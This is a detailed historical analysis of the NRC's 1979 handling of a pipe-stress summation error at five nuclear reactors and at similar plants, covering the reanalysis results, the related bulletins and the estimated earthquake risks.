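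The companies' soil method lowered the calculated stresses, but they kept the low damping that the original designers had assumed for the pipes, which raised the calculated loads. At a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) briefing on 28 June, Larry Shao put the older damping values for pipes at 0.5 to 1 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent in then-current guidance. The NRC also made the companies compare their results with an analysis that used then-current earthquake spectra and damping throughout, and the two gave essentially the same response. The companies' method was therefore fair for judging whether the plants were adequate in 1979, although it made the effect of the summation error much harder to see.

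FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee stand on bedrock, so the method was of no use there. Their owners kept the original floor spectra and reanalysed only the piping.

### Results at each plant

The table counts piping problems, which is what the engineers called stretches of pipe that they analysed as one model. The column for earthquake overstress shows how many of the problems needing hardware changes had supports altered because of that overstress. Maine Yankee's figures are for lines and supports, and Beaver Valley's repairs are given as a list of parts, because the available counts for those plants use different units.

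| Reactor | Ground | Reanalysed | Needing hardware changes | For earthquake overstress | Suspension lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | Rock | 19 lines | 2 supports | None | 24 May 1979 |
| FitzPatrick | Rock | 96 problems | 5 | 1 | 14 August 1979 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Soil | 69 piping systems | 6 supports, 3 new snubbers, at least 1 branch connection | Some | August 1979 |
| Surry 1 | Soil | 63 problems | 19 | 4 | 22 August 1979 |
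| Surry 2 | Soil | 62 problems | 17 | 7 | 26 March 1980 |

**Maine Yankee** needed the least work, and its owner reported on 2 April that the reanalysis was complete. The only changes were to two supports on the containment spray system, which cools the inside of the reactor building after an accident. Workers welded two stiffeners to each support's base plate because the plates were too flexible, a problem separate from the summation error. Denton ended the proceeding on 24 May. His staff had noticed that the plant's design earthquake was weaker than the one they would now require, and they continued to study that question while the reactor ran.

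**FitzPatrick** had the most piping analyses to rerun, and Stone and Webster reran them using SHOCK 3. Five led to hardware changes, which the NRC attributed to earthquake overstress in one case and, in the other four, to differences between the plant and its drawings, stresses from heat, or differences in modelling. By mid-August the owner had evaluated 608 of the plant's 989 supports and modified 29 of them, a few because the loads had risen significantly. It also added nine supports where the installed piping differed from the design.

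**Beaver Valley** needed six modified supports, three extra snubbers and at least one reinforced branch connection, where a smaller pipe joins a larger one, according to the NRC's answers to Hart. Stone and Webster's August report gives a slightly different count and the reasons for many of the changes. Of seven support modifications it explains, four made the support match its original design, one strengthened a design that had been marginal from the start, and two dealt with earthquake forces too great for a weld and a structural member. Two of the new snubbers were for pipes that would have been overstressed in both design earthquakes. Some of the repairs therefore addressed the weakness that had worried Denton in March.

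**Surry 1** took the longest of the reactors that had been running. On 5 June Virginia Electric asked to restart it immediately. Stone and Webster had completed its reanalysis of 24 of the 69 problems it then counted from the faulty program, and of 138 of about 873 supports. None of those supports needed work, and a quick look at the rest had found only four that did. In its cover letter to Stone and Webster's report, Virginia Electric called the effect on the piping "wholly incompatible with the severity of the Commission's Order" and reminded the NRC of the country's dependence on oil and the hot months ahead.

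The NRC refused the request. Later results show that the company had generalised too soon from the pipes it finished first. The NRC had run much the same risk in March, when it generalised from the first pipes at Beaver Valley. About two weeks after the request, NRC reviewers went to Boston, where Stone and Webster was handling 42 of Surry 1's problems. A contractor in California did the others. William Russell told the commissioners on 28 June that 11 of the 42 needed hardware changes to correct overstressed pipes. The reviewers had examined nine of these 11 in detail. Seven of the nine came from differences between the plant and its drawings, and only one from algebraic summation.

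By August the NRC counted 19 of the 63 problems as needing hardware changes, four of them because of earthquake overstress. Of the 487 supports inside the containment, 66 needed modification, though only a few had significantly higher loads. If the NRC had agreed to the June request, the reactor could have restarted with about 60 faulty supports still undiscovered. Most would probably have held, because only four of the 487 had a safety factor below two, meaning they could carry less than twice the calculated load before failing.

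The order of 22 August lifted the suspension, but the reactor stayed shut down while NRC inspectors still had doubts about anchor bolts and about whether the rest of the piping matched its drawings, issues they were also checking at other plants. Surry 1 restarted on 25 October, 64 days after the order and 224 days after the shutdown deadline. In its final report, in January 1980, Stone and Webster said that 20 problems had needed hardware changes. Workers had added, altered or removed 63 supports to reduce stress in the pipes, but had not needed to change the pipes themselves.

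**Surry 2** was already out of service when the order came, so its owner finished Unit 1 first. The NRC lifted the suspension on 26 March 1980 and allowed the reactor to start once the remaining modifications were in place. A similar proportion of problems needed hardware changes as at Unit 1, but seven of the 17 involved earthquake overstress, and higher loads caused about half the support changes inside the containment. Outside the containment, 81 of 220 supports needed work. Russell's figure of one in nine, from a partial review of Unit 1, would have been a poor guide to these results.

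### Running before the work was finished

The NRC let FitzPatrick, Beaver Valley and Surry 1 run for a time before their owners had finished the analysis and repairs. Hendrie summed up the argument at the June briefing: the owner had analysed and repaired one part of the plant, and analysed but not yet repaired another, but could make a case for running in the meantime. FitzPatrick's owner also wanted to start with some supports it had not analysed at all. Edson Case, Denton's deputy, thought the staff might be able to use the finished supports to predict what they would find in the others.

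The NRC chose the order of work so that any surprises would be in less important places, which made relying on the projection safer. At Surry 1, the owner had to finish the piping and every support inside the containment before startup. Of the 438 remaining supports outside, it completed 46 first because they held safety injection, spray and auxiliary feedwater pipes. The rest were on systems such as component cooling, which carries heat away from pumps and other equipment. A failure there could not have drained the reactor, because all the piping that holds reactor coolant is inside the containment.

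Duquesne Light, Beaver Valley's owner, wanted to run the reactor only until its fuel was used up. In its *Request to Modify the Commission's March 13, 1979 "Order to Show Cause"*, it estimated that this would take six to seven weeks. It planned to modify about two dozen supports for component cooling water during the refuelling that followed. It brought the pipes and supports within acceptable limits for the larger earthquake before startup, and left support changes for the smaller earthquake until after it.

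The code's stress limit was stricter for the smaller earthquake, so a pipe that met only the limit for the larger one should still work in either, but might need inspection afterwards. In March, Denton had cited excessive stresses in the smaller earthquake as a reason to act urgently. By August his staff had much better evidence that the pipes would survive the larger one, so the remaining failures to meet the stricter limit mattered less.

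The NRC addressed this gap with a condition that all three owners accepted. If the instruments on site recorded shaking above 0.01 g, the reactor had to shut down so that inspectors could examine any piping not yet cleared for the operating basis earthquake. At Surry, this threshold was one seventh of the operating basis earthquake and the level at which the instruments began to record. Like the earthquake watch that Hendrie had rejected, the rule could not strengthen the piping, but it would keep a reactor from running with hidden damage after a tremor.

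If the owner of Surry 1 found a support outside the containment with a safety factor below two, it had to tell the NRC within 24 hours and then treat the whole system as out of action until it had repaired the support or shown that the pipe did not need it. FitzPatrick's owner accepted similar terms and also planned to finish the analysis for at least one of each pair of redundant safety systems within 30 days.

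The commissioners stayed involved in these decisions. In early August, Denton sent all five of them the documents to review before he issued the order (Denton, 1979, *Draft Order and Safety Evaluation Relating to Surry Unit No. 1 Operation*). They had not had time for such a review in March. Virginia Electric met its 60-day deadline for the remaining supports in December and planned to complete the hardware by 1 February 1980. It later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that everything was finished and asked it to lift the rest of the order.

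### Two corrections in opposite directions

The engineers reanalysed 221 problems across FitzPatrick and the two Surry reactors. They changed hardware for 41 of them, only 12 because of earthquake overstress. In its final report on Surry 1, Stone and Webster concluded that the faulty program had "no major effect" on the piping's ability to withstand earthquakes.

The repair counts for the soil sites cannot support that conclusion, because the engineers changed two things at once. Replacing algebraic summation generally raised the calculated loads, while soil-structure interaction analysis lowered the shaking that produced them. One change can hide the effect of the other. Suppose that pressure and weight account for 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of stress in a pipe and that the limit is 27,000 psi.

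| Calculation | Earthquake stress (psi) | Total (psi) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original floor spectrum, algebraic summation | 16,000 | 21,000 | Yes |
| Original floor spectrum, SRSS | 24,000 | 29,000 | No |
| New floor spectrum, half as strong, SRSS | 12,000 | 17,000 | Yes |
| The same, with the NRC's 50 percent increase | 18,000 | 23,000 | Yes |

With the original spectrum, correcting the summation alone would have put the pipe over the limit. The top and bottom rows don't show this. The pipe passes in both, with slightly more stress in the bottom row, so it would need no repair and would add nothing to the count.

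Surry 1 may have had many such pipes, since 56 of its 63 problems used the new soil spectra. The NRC said the company turned to the soil method when a stress came out above the limit. If that was true of all 56, most of the plant's problems failed with the original spectra. But Stone and Webster listed the method among the decisions Virginia Electric made at the start of the work, so the engineers may never have run some of those pipes with the original spectra. So at most 56 problems failed in this way, and the true number is unknown.

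The Beaver Valley results come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In March, several of the first piping systems that engineers reanalyzed exceeded their limits, almost certainly in calculations that used the original spectra. By August, with the soil method, corrected inputs and less strict rules for some supports, about ten parts needed changes.

The NRC's counts separate repairs for earthquake overstress from repairs for other causes, but a pipe with a missing support and an understated load could fail for both reasons. Some repairs attributed to differences from the drawings may therefore have been partly due to the summation error. Some repairs attributed to earthquake overstress may also have been due to a new model of the pipe, which could raise the calculated earthquake load.

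FitzPatrick shows the effect of the error most clearly because its reanalysis did not use the soil method. Only one of its 96 problems needed support changes for earthquake overstress, which is fairly strong evidence that correcting the summation rarely pushed that plant's pipes over their limits. The same may not be true of Surry, where 11 of 125 problems needed such changes even after the engineers had lowered the assumed shaking.

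The NRC never asked for the direct test of the summation error, which would have been to run each pipe twice with the same model and floor spectrum, changing only the rule for combining the loads. It told Hart that the review had aimed to find out whether the pipes met their design criteria and to fix those that did not, and that it had no stress figures for the unmodified piping at any plant except Beaver Valley. At Surry 1, the original calculations behind the 1971 stress figures no longer existed. As a result, nobody measured how much the error had reduced the plants' safety margin. This hardly mattered for the decision to restart, since a pipe that passes a realistic analysis is acceptable whatever the old program did.

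## Reactors with the same error that kept running

Designers had also used algebraic summation at 20 other operating reactors, and the NRC ordered none of them to shut down. The staff first heard of another such reactor from an anonymous telephone caller, who said its designers had used the method with the program ADLPIPE. William Russell described the call at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *230th General Meeting* (1979), a June session of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of independent experts. He dated the call to about 2 May, but he probably meant early April, because it led to a bulletin dated 14 April.

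The staff then telephoned other licensees. Florida Power and Light reported that the pipes at Turkey Point 3 and 4 had been analysed with WESTDYN, the Westinghouse program descended from ADLPIPE, and that the company had already reanalysed them and found them within limits. Westinghouse was a reactor supplier, so the suppliers' answers to the staff's questions in March about other programs were evidently wrong or incomplete.

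### Bulletin 79-07

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) went to every company with an operating licence or a construction permit. Each had to identify any safety piping that its designers had analysed by algebraic summation, supply listings of the programs used, and explain how all its piping programs had been checked. Owners of affected plants also had to submit a plan for re-evaluating the pipes and supports, and estimate how much the error reduced the plant's ability to withstand an earthquake in the meantime. Nobody had made such an estimate for the five reactors before the NRC shut them down. Owners of operating reactors had 10 days to reply, and companies still building reactors had 45.

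The replies brought the total to 25 operating reactors, including the original five. The staff found the method in General Electric's DAPS and the Franklin Institute's PIPDYN 2, as well as in SHOCK 2, ADLPIPE and WESTDYN. It also found that SHOCK 2 had been used outside the five plants, on four cooling-water lines at Point Beach 1 and 2 in Wisconsin. Stone and Webster's list of 9 March had therefore omitted these two reactors, though the pipes involved were minor.

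Hendrie wrote to Dingell on 27 June that, according to the NRC's preliminary information, about two dozen plants had used the method, half of them extensively. By October the agency put only eight reactors in the "extensive" group.

Hart asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission what it was doing about errors in other design programs. The commission replied that it was extending its test problems to more companies' piping programs but did not individually review programs for buildings and other systems. A company could justify one of those programs by showing that it was publicly available, well recognised and long in use. ADLPIPE, open to the public since 1968, might well have met those criteria.

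### The 25 reactors

The table follows the list that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave Hart, which was current on 5 October 1979. The entry for Indian Point 3 also draws on the staff's June briefings, because that reactor was still running then.

| What happened | Reactors | Piping analysed by algebraic summation |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down, or kept shut, by order | Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Surry 1 and 2 | Extensive |
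| Shut down by order | Maine Yankee | 19 lines, at first thought to be extensive |
| Shut down voluntarily | Brunswick 1 and 2 | Extensive |
| Shut down under its licence conditions because of faulty snubbers | Pilgrim 1 | Recirculation and main steam lines |
| Already down in June, with restart dependent on staff approval | Salem 1 | Extensive |
| Running in June, down for refuelling by October | Indian Point 3 | Extensive |
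| No shutdown required | Cook 1 and 2, Robinson 2, Turkey Point 3 and 4, Zion 1 and 2 | Main coolant loop, and some other lines at Cook |
| No shutdown required | Cooper, Ginna, Indian Point 2, Millstone 1 and 2, Nine Mile Point 1 | Limited, at most seven systems |
| No shutdown required | Point Beach 1 and 2 | Four cooling-water lines in the radioactive waste system |

The NRC also listed four reactors under construction. The method had been used extensively at Salem 2, and in a few systems at Forked River and two Washington State units. The owners had to finish the reanalysis and any repairs before starting up the reactors or getting a licence.

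Four operating reactors outside the original five had also relied extensively on the method: Brunswick 1 and 2 in North Carolina, Salem 1 in New Jersey and Indian Point 3 in New York. They are the best test of whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated similar plants alike. The Brunswick units did shut down, but partly because their owner needed to repair pipe supports that were smaller than the design required, according to the commission's *Bulletin 79-14* (1979). Both were running again by late June, with some of the reanalysis unfinished.

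### Gilinsky's question

Commissioner Gilinsky raised the issue of equal treatment at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's briefing on 28 June. He first asked whether Salem 1's owner would have to resolve the piping problems before restarting the reactor. Russell said the staff would at least have to be satisfied that it could run acceptably during the remaining work. Darrell Eisenhut, who led the briefing, added that the staff had drawn up a chart of all the operating plants, and that the owner of any reactor that was shut down or about to shut down had to justify restarting it.

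Gilinsky then asked, "Are we using a consistent standard for all of the plants?" Eisenhut thought so, but then admitted that he had not quite understood the question. Edson Case, Denton's deputy, said the technical standard was consistent. He explained that the agency had issued orders to the five plants but did not need to for other plants that were shut down, because it had agreed with their owners on what they would do before restart.

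The staff gave three reasons for treating the plants differently. Many had used the method on only a few pipes, some of the others had used more cautious methods elsewhere in their analysis, and owners had justified running the plants while they finished the work.

The method's limited use is a good explanation for why most of the 20 reactors kept running. At seven, the method had mainly affected the main coolant loop, the very large pipes between the reactor and the steam generators. Russell told the advisory committee that these pipes are short and stiff, typically with three points of support, and have fairly high natural frequencies. Sideways shaking therefore causes little of the up-and-down movement that algebraic summation could wrongly cancel, and the reanalysis changed the stresses very little. At Point Beach, the four affected lines had no part in shutting the reactor down or coping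 with an accident, and operators could isolate them.

The second reason matters most for Brunswick and Indian Point 3. At Indian Point 3, the designers had calculated loads for the smaller design earthquake and multiplied them by a factor to get loads for the larger one, a method the staff considered very conservative. They had also assumed shaking in two directions at once instead of three. Russell counted this in the plant's favour, but it is less convincing because, although there are fewer loads to cancel each other, the calculation leaves out one direction of shaking. Russell told the committee that where designers had assumed only two directions, the staff wanted the loads added as absolute values, and that this had meant raising some stresses.

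By June the staff also had evidence it had lacked in March. Russell reported that correcting the summation typically raised stresses by no more than 50 percent. This is close to the ADLPIPE worked example, where the correct earthquake moment was 45 percent above the program's result. In most cases the direct effect of the shaking was also a small part of the total stress. The staff could therefore add a similar increase to the original stresses at Brunswick and Indian Point 3 and judge whether the pipes would still pass.

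These reasons justify letting the reactors run once the staff had examined them, but do not explain why some ran before then. Indian Point 3 was still operating on 14 June, two months after the bulletin, when Russell told the committee that the staff expected to issue its written safety evaluation "very shortly". The owners of the five reactors had to shut them down before making their case.

Maine Yankee had 19 affected lines, compared with 10 at Indian Point 2, which the NRC never required to shut down. Maine Yankee would probably have stayed in operation if the NRC had sent its owner the April bulletin instead of the March order.

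Eisenhut defended the distinction by saying that Brunswick and Pilgrim had stayed shut down until their owners could justify restarting, and that the owners of the plants under order still had not done so. This was true of four of the five plants, but the NRC had lifted Maine Yankee's suspension a month earlier. But the March orders required all the reanalysis and repairs before restart, while the bulletin required a plan and an estimate of the interim risk. The difference was shrinking by the time of the briefing, because the staff was reviewing a proposal to run Beaver Valley with some work unfinished and expected a similar one for FitzPatrick within days.

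On balance, Case's answer was fair for the end of June. By then the staff was asking much the same question about every plant, whether its pipes would probably hold while the owner finished the work. But before the staff had an answer, it kept some reactors shut and let others run. The best defence of this is that the staff had more reason for alarm in March than in April, because the first corrected results from Beaver Valley were bad and the first from Turkey Point were good. However, neither set of results showed much about the pipes at Indian Point 3.

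At the same briefing, Larry Shao told the commissioners that two of the oldest licensed plants, Yankee Rowe and La Crosse, had no specific earthquake design. Two more, Big Rock Point and Dresden 1, were built to the earthquake rules for ordinary buildings. The NRC was dealing with these plants through a review of 11 of the oldest reactors, and had been studying their earthquake resistance for about a year.

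One possible explanation is that the agency was enforcing each plant's own design basis. The licences for the five assumed that the piping met a stated earthquake standard, and the error invalidated the evidence that it did. Yankee Rowe had no such evidence in the first place. That may be a reasonable way to enforce a licence, but it means a reactor with a faulty earthquake analysis could be treated more strictly than one with no analysis at all.

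### The Babcock and Wilcox reactors

Hart's question about why other Babcock and Wilcox reactors had kept running after Three Mile Island was also about equal treatment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly argued that a single earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the emergency cooling.

This argument distinguishes the five plants from the Babcock and Wilcox reactors but not from Indian Point 3. Designers had also used algebraic summation extensively there, and one earthquake would have shaken all the affected pipes.

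Besides the new training and pressure settings at the Babcock and Wilcox plants, the agency thought the auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to the steam generators, was unlikely to fail to start. It also cited calculations by Babcock and Wilcox, which reportedly reproduced the steam bubbles that had formed at Three Mile Island and showed good cooling in several other cases where feedwater failed. The NRC accepted these supplier calculations as part of its case for letting reactors run only weeks after it had shut five down because a designer's calculations were wrong.

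According to a note in the answer, Commissioner Bradford agreed that the changes were prudent and gave considerably more assurance. But he was waiting for a review of how these reactors responded to losing feedwater, and that review ended in temporary shutdowns at all the other Babcock and Wilcox plants. Those plants therefore differed from the five mainly in when they shut down.

### Anchor bolts

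The summation error was one of several problems with earthquake protection that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was pursuing that spring. It had issued *Bulletin 79-02* (1979) on 8 March, the day its staff learned how PIPESTRESS added loads. The bulletin concerned the expansion bolts that fasten pipe supports to concrete. These bolts grip the sides of a drilled hole when tightened. If one pulls out, the support no longer holds the pipe.

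During a refuelling outage in 1978, the owner of Millstone 1 in Connecticut had found that some supports for safety equipment had failed. Many bolts in the undamaged supports were not tight enough. At Shoreham, a reactor under construction on Long Island, more than half of the bolt installations were deficient. Designers there had also assumed that the steel base plates were rigid, although nearly half were not. A plate that bends can put more load on some bolts than a rigid one would. (Maine Yankee's owner stiffened two supports for this reason.)

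The NRC told owners to recalculate the bolt loads and test the installed bolts. Each bolt had to be able to hold four or five times its design load, depending on its type. Owners had 120 days, and the agency said they did not have to shut a reactor down just for the inspection.

This is hard to reconcile with the 48-hour order that followed five days later. Supports had actually failed at Millstone, while the case against the five reactors rested entirely on calculations. The large safety factors partly explain the difference, since a badly installed bolt might still hold its load. The staff also had no calculation like the one for Beaver Valley, showing that an earthquake would overstress a particular plant's safety systems. But it had little idea how many bad bolts operating plants had.

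In June, Russell told the commissioners that some plants had many installation defects and others had very few. At some plants, workers who went to test the bolts found that the whole support was missing.

In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set criteria for running reactors in the interim if their supports fell short of the required safety factors. It based the criteria on its reviews of Duane Arnold in Iowa and Crystal River in Florida, and published them in a supplement to its bulletin, *Pipe Support Base Plate Designs Using Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts* (1979). In November the NRC revised the bulletin again because licensees had not adequately addressed several parts of it.

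### Valve weights

Many other plants used the same heavier-than-listed valves that had led Stone and Webster to re-examine Beaver Valley's pipes. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-04*, issued on 30 March 1979, Velan's drawings listed the six-inch valve at 225 pounds, but it weighed 450. The three-inch valve weighed 85 pounds instead of 60, and the four-inch valve weighed 135 instead of 100. Beaver Valley, North Anna 1 and Salem 1 had all reported that the listed weights were wrong.

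The staff explained to the commissioners how the valve weights could be wrong. Some weights on the drawings were estimates from before the valves were made. A utility might also order a valve for a certain pressure and accept a stronger, heavier one from the manufacturer's stock, without anyone rechecking the pipe. Velan's quality-assurance programme did not cover weight, so even a careful utility could have received the wrong figure.

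The consequences were small. Of the 65 facilities that had replied by late June, 48 used the valves, and the staff knew of one overstressed hanger and some minor adjustments. A doubled valve weight affects only the pipe around that valve, while the mistake in adding loads could affect every pipe that the program analysed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later issued a notice that another manufacturer besides Velan had supplied wrong figures for its valves. The valves weighed up to 40 percent more than originally stated. Their centres of gravity were a bigger problem, lying 15 to 20 inches from the reference point instead of about five. An earthquake twists a pipe harder when the valve's weight sits farther from the pipe.

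### Plants not built as drawn

The most far-reaching search began because engineers found that plants did not match their drawings. On 28 June, Russell showed the commissioners a list of 11 operating reactors with significant differences. Some supports were missing, undersized, of the wrong type or in the wrong place. One 13-foot run of pipe, shown as straight in the drawings, had a bend that shifted it sideways by six feet.

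In Bulletin 79-14, issued four days later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed the reactors and their faults. St. Lucie in Florida had supports on the wrong pipes. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the main steam line supports were missing some stiffening plates and would have been overstressed.

Nine of the 11 reactors were also on the list of plants that had used algebraic summation. The NRC had told the owners of those plants to use as-built conditions in their reanalysis, so their engineers were looking for faults. That probably explains the overlap better than the idea that the method made builders careless. It also suggested that there were more faults to find at other plants.

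On 28 March, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had petitioned the NRC to have licensees re-evaluate their design earthquakes and inspect the plants against their specifications. Bulletin 79-14 met much of the request for inspections. Every licensee had to check the routes of its pipes, the position and type of the supports, and the weight and location of the valves. Licensees had 60 days to inspect accessible piping in one of each set of redundant systems and in every system without a backup, and 120 days for everything else. If a fault affected whether a system could work, the licensee had to follow the reactor's existing licence conditions, which could require a shutdown.

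On 18 July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised *IE Bulletin No. 79-14* (1979) to clarify that it covered safety piping at least two and a half inches in diameter, along with smaller earthquake-resistant pipes that designers had analysed dynamically by computer.

### How long the work took

Toledo Edison, which ran Davis-Besse, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in October 1979 that none of the discrepancies it had found in accessible piping would stop a system from working. Other owners needed far longer, and in 1988 Georgia Power told the NRC that it would finish the Bulletin 79-14 modifications at Hatch 1 by the end of the reactor's 1990 refuelling outage, 11 years after the bulletin.

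The NRC hired Parameter, Inc., a Wisconsin engineering firm, to review whether owners had dealt with the bulletins. The firm's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* found that the agency could close the summation bulletin for 111 of 124 facilities and proposed follow-up at the other 13. Its *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-04* found that the valve-weight bulletin could be closed for 117 of 127. The firm worked from utilities' replies and NRC documents, so an open item might mean missing evidence rather than a weak pipe. Both reports left the final check to the inspections under Bulletin 79-14.

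The firm's *Closeout Status of IE Bulletin 79-02* (Lofy, 1985) also listed 11 reactors that still had follow-up items on anchor bolts. They included Surry 2, which the NRC had ordered to stay shut, and Indian Point 3, which it had allowed to run. The NRC was still settling questions about both more than six years after the first bulletin.

The cost of this work is harder to establish than the cost of the five shutdowns, because owners did much of it during normal outages and alongside other changes. *Historical Development of the Seismic Requirements for Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (Stevenson, 2003) reports that once engineers began using floor spectra in the late 1960s, the peak accelerations they had to design for rose from less than 1 g to between 5 and 10 g, and the amount of piping analysis grew sharply. Designers responded by fitting too many snubbers, which were expensive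 and unreliable and needed constant testing. A snubber that jams can also stop a hot pipe from expanding, which adds stress every time the plant heats up. Stevenson's account concerns earthquake rules in general, but it is a reason not to count every support added after 1979 as a gain in safety.

The NRC kept the interim criteria it had developed for the bulletins. Its *IN 95-09* (1995) shows that the agency's 1991 guidance on whether degraded pipes and supports could still do their job referred back to Bulletins 79-02 and 79-14. An owner who found a support below its design margin could keep the reactor running while arranging a repair, if the support met the interim criteria. This was closer to how the agency had treated Indian Point 3 than to the order of 13 March.

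## How great the danger was

Whether the NRC was too strict with the five reactors, or too lenient with Indian Point 3, depends on how likely the unrepaired pipes were to cause an accident. People who argued about the shutdown often treated four different chances as one: that an earthquake of a given strength strikes the plant, that it pushes a calculated stress over the allowable limit, that a pipe or support breaks, and that the core then suffers damage. For earthquakes of any one strength,

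yearly chance of core damage = yearly chance of the earthquake × chance that it disables essential equipment × chance that the core then goes without cooling

and the total risk is the sum over earthquakes of every strength. The allowable stress appears nowhere in this formula, so engineers need other evidence to say how likely an overstressed pipe is to break.

### How often the ground would shake

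On 27 March 1979, two weeks after the orders, Denton gave Congress an estimate of between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance of shaking stronger than the design basis earthquake at each of the four sites. The chance of exceeding the smaller operating basis earthquake was roughly five times as high. These estimates came from existing studies of peak ground acceleration in the eastern United States, and Denton did not say how uncertain they were.

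The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised them for Senator Hart. It searched the studies that were readily available, by American and Canadian government scientists among others, and gave each site a range of return periods. A return period is the average time between earthquakes of at least a given strength, over a span much longer than the period itself. If earthquakes strike at random with a return period of T years, the chance of at least one in t years is

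P = 1 − e<sup>−t/T</sup>

An earthquake with a return period of 1,000 years has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of occurring during a 150-day outage and a 4 percent chance during a plant's 40-year life.

The table gives the commission's return periods for the design basis earthquake. The last two columns are calculated with the formula from the response-spectrum figures and the length of each outage until the order was lifted.

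| Site | Return period by peak acceleration (years) | Return period by response spectrum (years) | Chance during the outage | Chance in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry (Unit 1) | Over 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 | 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 1,100 | 2% to 8% |
| Beaver Valley | 1,000 to 10,000 | 800 to 7,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 1,900 | 0.6% to 5% |
| FitzPatrick | Over 1,000 | 300 to 4,000 | 1 in 9,600 to 1 in 720 | 1% to 12% |
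| Maine Yankee | 250 to 3,500 | 50 to 700 | 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 260 | 6% to 55% |

The chance that at least one of the four reactors would have experienced its design basis earthquake during these outages was between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 150. Maine Yankee accounts for roughly half of that chance, although its outage was the shortest. Its designers had assumed the weakest earthquake of the five plants, and its area has more earthquakes than the other sites. Stone and Webster had also used the faulty program least at Maine Yankee.

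The response-spectrum figures are probably too pessimistic. The original designers used spectra with a milder shape than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1979 standard, so a smaller earthquake could exceed them, but they also assumed low damping for the pipes, which made their designs more conservative. For Beaver Valley and Surry, the commission judged that the two differences roughly cancelled and that the peak-acceleration figures were the better guide. At the commission's June briefing, Larry Shao said much the same about Maine Yankee's spectrum and damping, but called the plant's low peak acceleration "a different story". Based on peak acceleration, the chance of an earthquake exceeding Maine Yankee's design basis in 40 years was still between 1 and 15 percent.

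All these numbers are rough. They are based mostly on historical accounts of what people had felt, because instruments had recorded few strong earthquakes in the East. The commission warned that estimates for a single site could differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the seismologist's assumptions.

On 17 April 1979, during the shutdown, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake occurred about 10 kilometres west of Maine Yankee, one of the five plants. People in the control room felt it, but it did no damage anywhere and was too weak to trigger the site's recorder, which was set to start at 0.01 g. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the strength of the pipes. The NRC's staff concluded that the shaking had stayed below the level of the operating basis earthquake, but that an earthquake of the same size closer to the plant might equal or exceed that level.

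The Nuclear Regulatory Commission equated the design basis earthquakes with magnitudes of only about 4.5 to 5.3. An earthquake of that size near a plant could test its pipes without causing a disaster in the surrounding towns. These estimates help answer an objection from two members of the public, Carl and Patricia Hemmer, who wrote to President Carter that an earthquake strong enough to threaten the reactors would kill far more people in collapsing buildings and bridges. Denton replied that the agency had to prevent serious contamination whether or not the earthquake damaged populated areas.

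### How much shaking would overstress the pipes

Hart asked how strong an earthquake would have pushed the unmodified pipes past their allowable stresses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could estimate this only for Beaver Valley. At the full design acceleration of 0.125 g, about 95 percent of the calculated stresses and loads on pipes, supports and nozzles would have stayed within their limits. The other 5 percent might have stayed within them only at a much lower acceleration, possibly as low as 0.05 g.

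That is less than Beaver Valley's operating basis earthquake of 0.06 g. The commission thought it corresponded to an earthquake of about magnitude 4.6, with a return period of hundreds of years or more. If the return period were 400 years, the chance of such an earthquake would be 10 percent over the plant's life and about 1 in 4,800 in any month. The estimate therefore supports what the reviewers in Boston had reported in March, that a few systems would exceed their limits even in the smaller design earthquake.

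The commission's estimate probably makes the unrepaired plant look safer than it was. The commission used the newer soil analysis, which lowered the assumed shaking, and the relaxed rules that had allowed many supports to pass. With the original floor spectra, more than 5 percent of the values would presumably have exceeded their limits. The commission also didn't know exactly how far each point was overstressed when it made the estimate.

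The feedwater pipe from the Beaver Valley reanalysis helps show what 0.05 g would mean. Its stress limit was 27,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and pressure and weight accounted for 4,832 psi. That pipe passed, but suppose another with the same limit and steady loads had just reached its limit at 0.05 g. The earthquake stress would then be about 22,200 psi. At 0.125 g it would be two and a half times as high, bringing the calculated total to about 60,000 psi, or 2.2 times the limit. The danger depends on what happens to a pipe at about twice its limit.

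### Whether an overstressed pipe would break

Denton's list of safety margins for Congress, which Kenneke attached to his April memorandum, covered more than strong steel and oversized pipes. Several of the margins lay in the way engineers calculated the loads:

- They widened the peaks of each floor spectrum, so that a pipe would get the full amplification even if its natural frequency was slightly different from the building's.
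- For equipment with several supports, the staff required them to apply the strongest floor motion at every support.
- They assumed low damping for the building, then for any structure inside it, and again for the equipment, so the caution multiplied.

Other margins came from how metal behaves. The code's limits assume steady loads, but each swing in an earthquake is brief and carries limited energy, so it may end before the metal fails. If one structural member fails, nearby members may carry its load.

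This was a general account of current practice, and parts of it did not fit the five plants. Denton counted the severity of the design earthquake among the margins, saying it was greater than any earthquake likely to occur in a plant's lifetime. The return periods that the commission later gave Hart make that doubtful for Maine Yankee and possibly for FitzPatrick. Denton also cited the practice of assuming shaking in three directions, with both horizontal motions equally strong. The commission's table of original design data lists only two components of motion for each of the five plants.

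Hendrie and Shao were confident about the pipes themselves. At the June briefing, Hendrie called piping systems "enormously ductile and tough" compared with masonry and buildings. Shao pointed out that a pipe designed for high pressure has a reserve of strength against earthquakes. Pressure p in a pipe of radius r and wall thickness t produces a stress of pr/t around the circumference and half that, pr/2t, along the length. Earthquakes mainly bend pipes, which adds stress along the length, where a wall thick enough for the pressure has strength to spare. This reserve does not strengthen the pipes' supports, and it is smaller in low-pressure pipes, which can have thinner walls.

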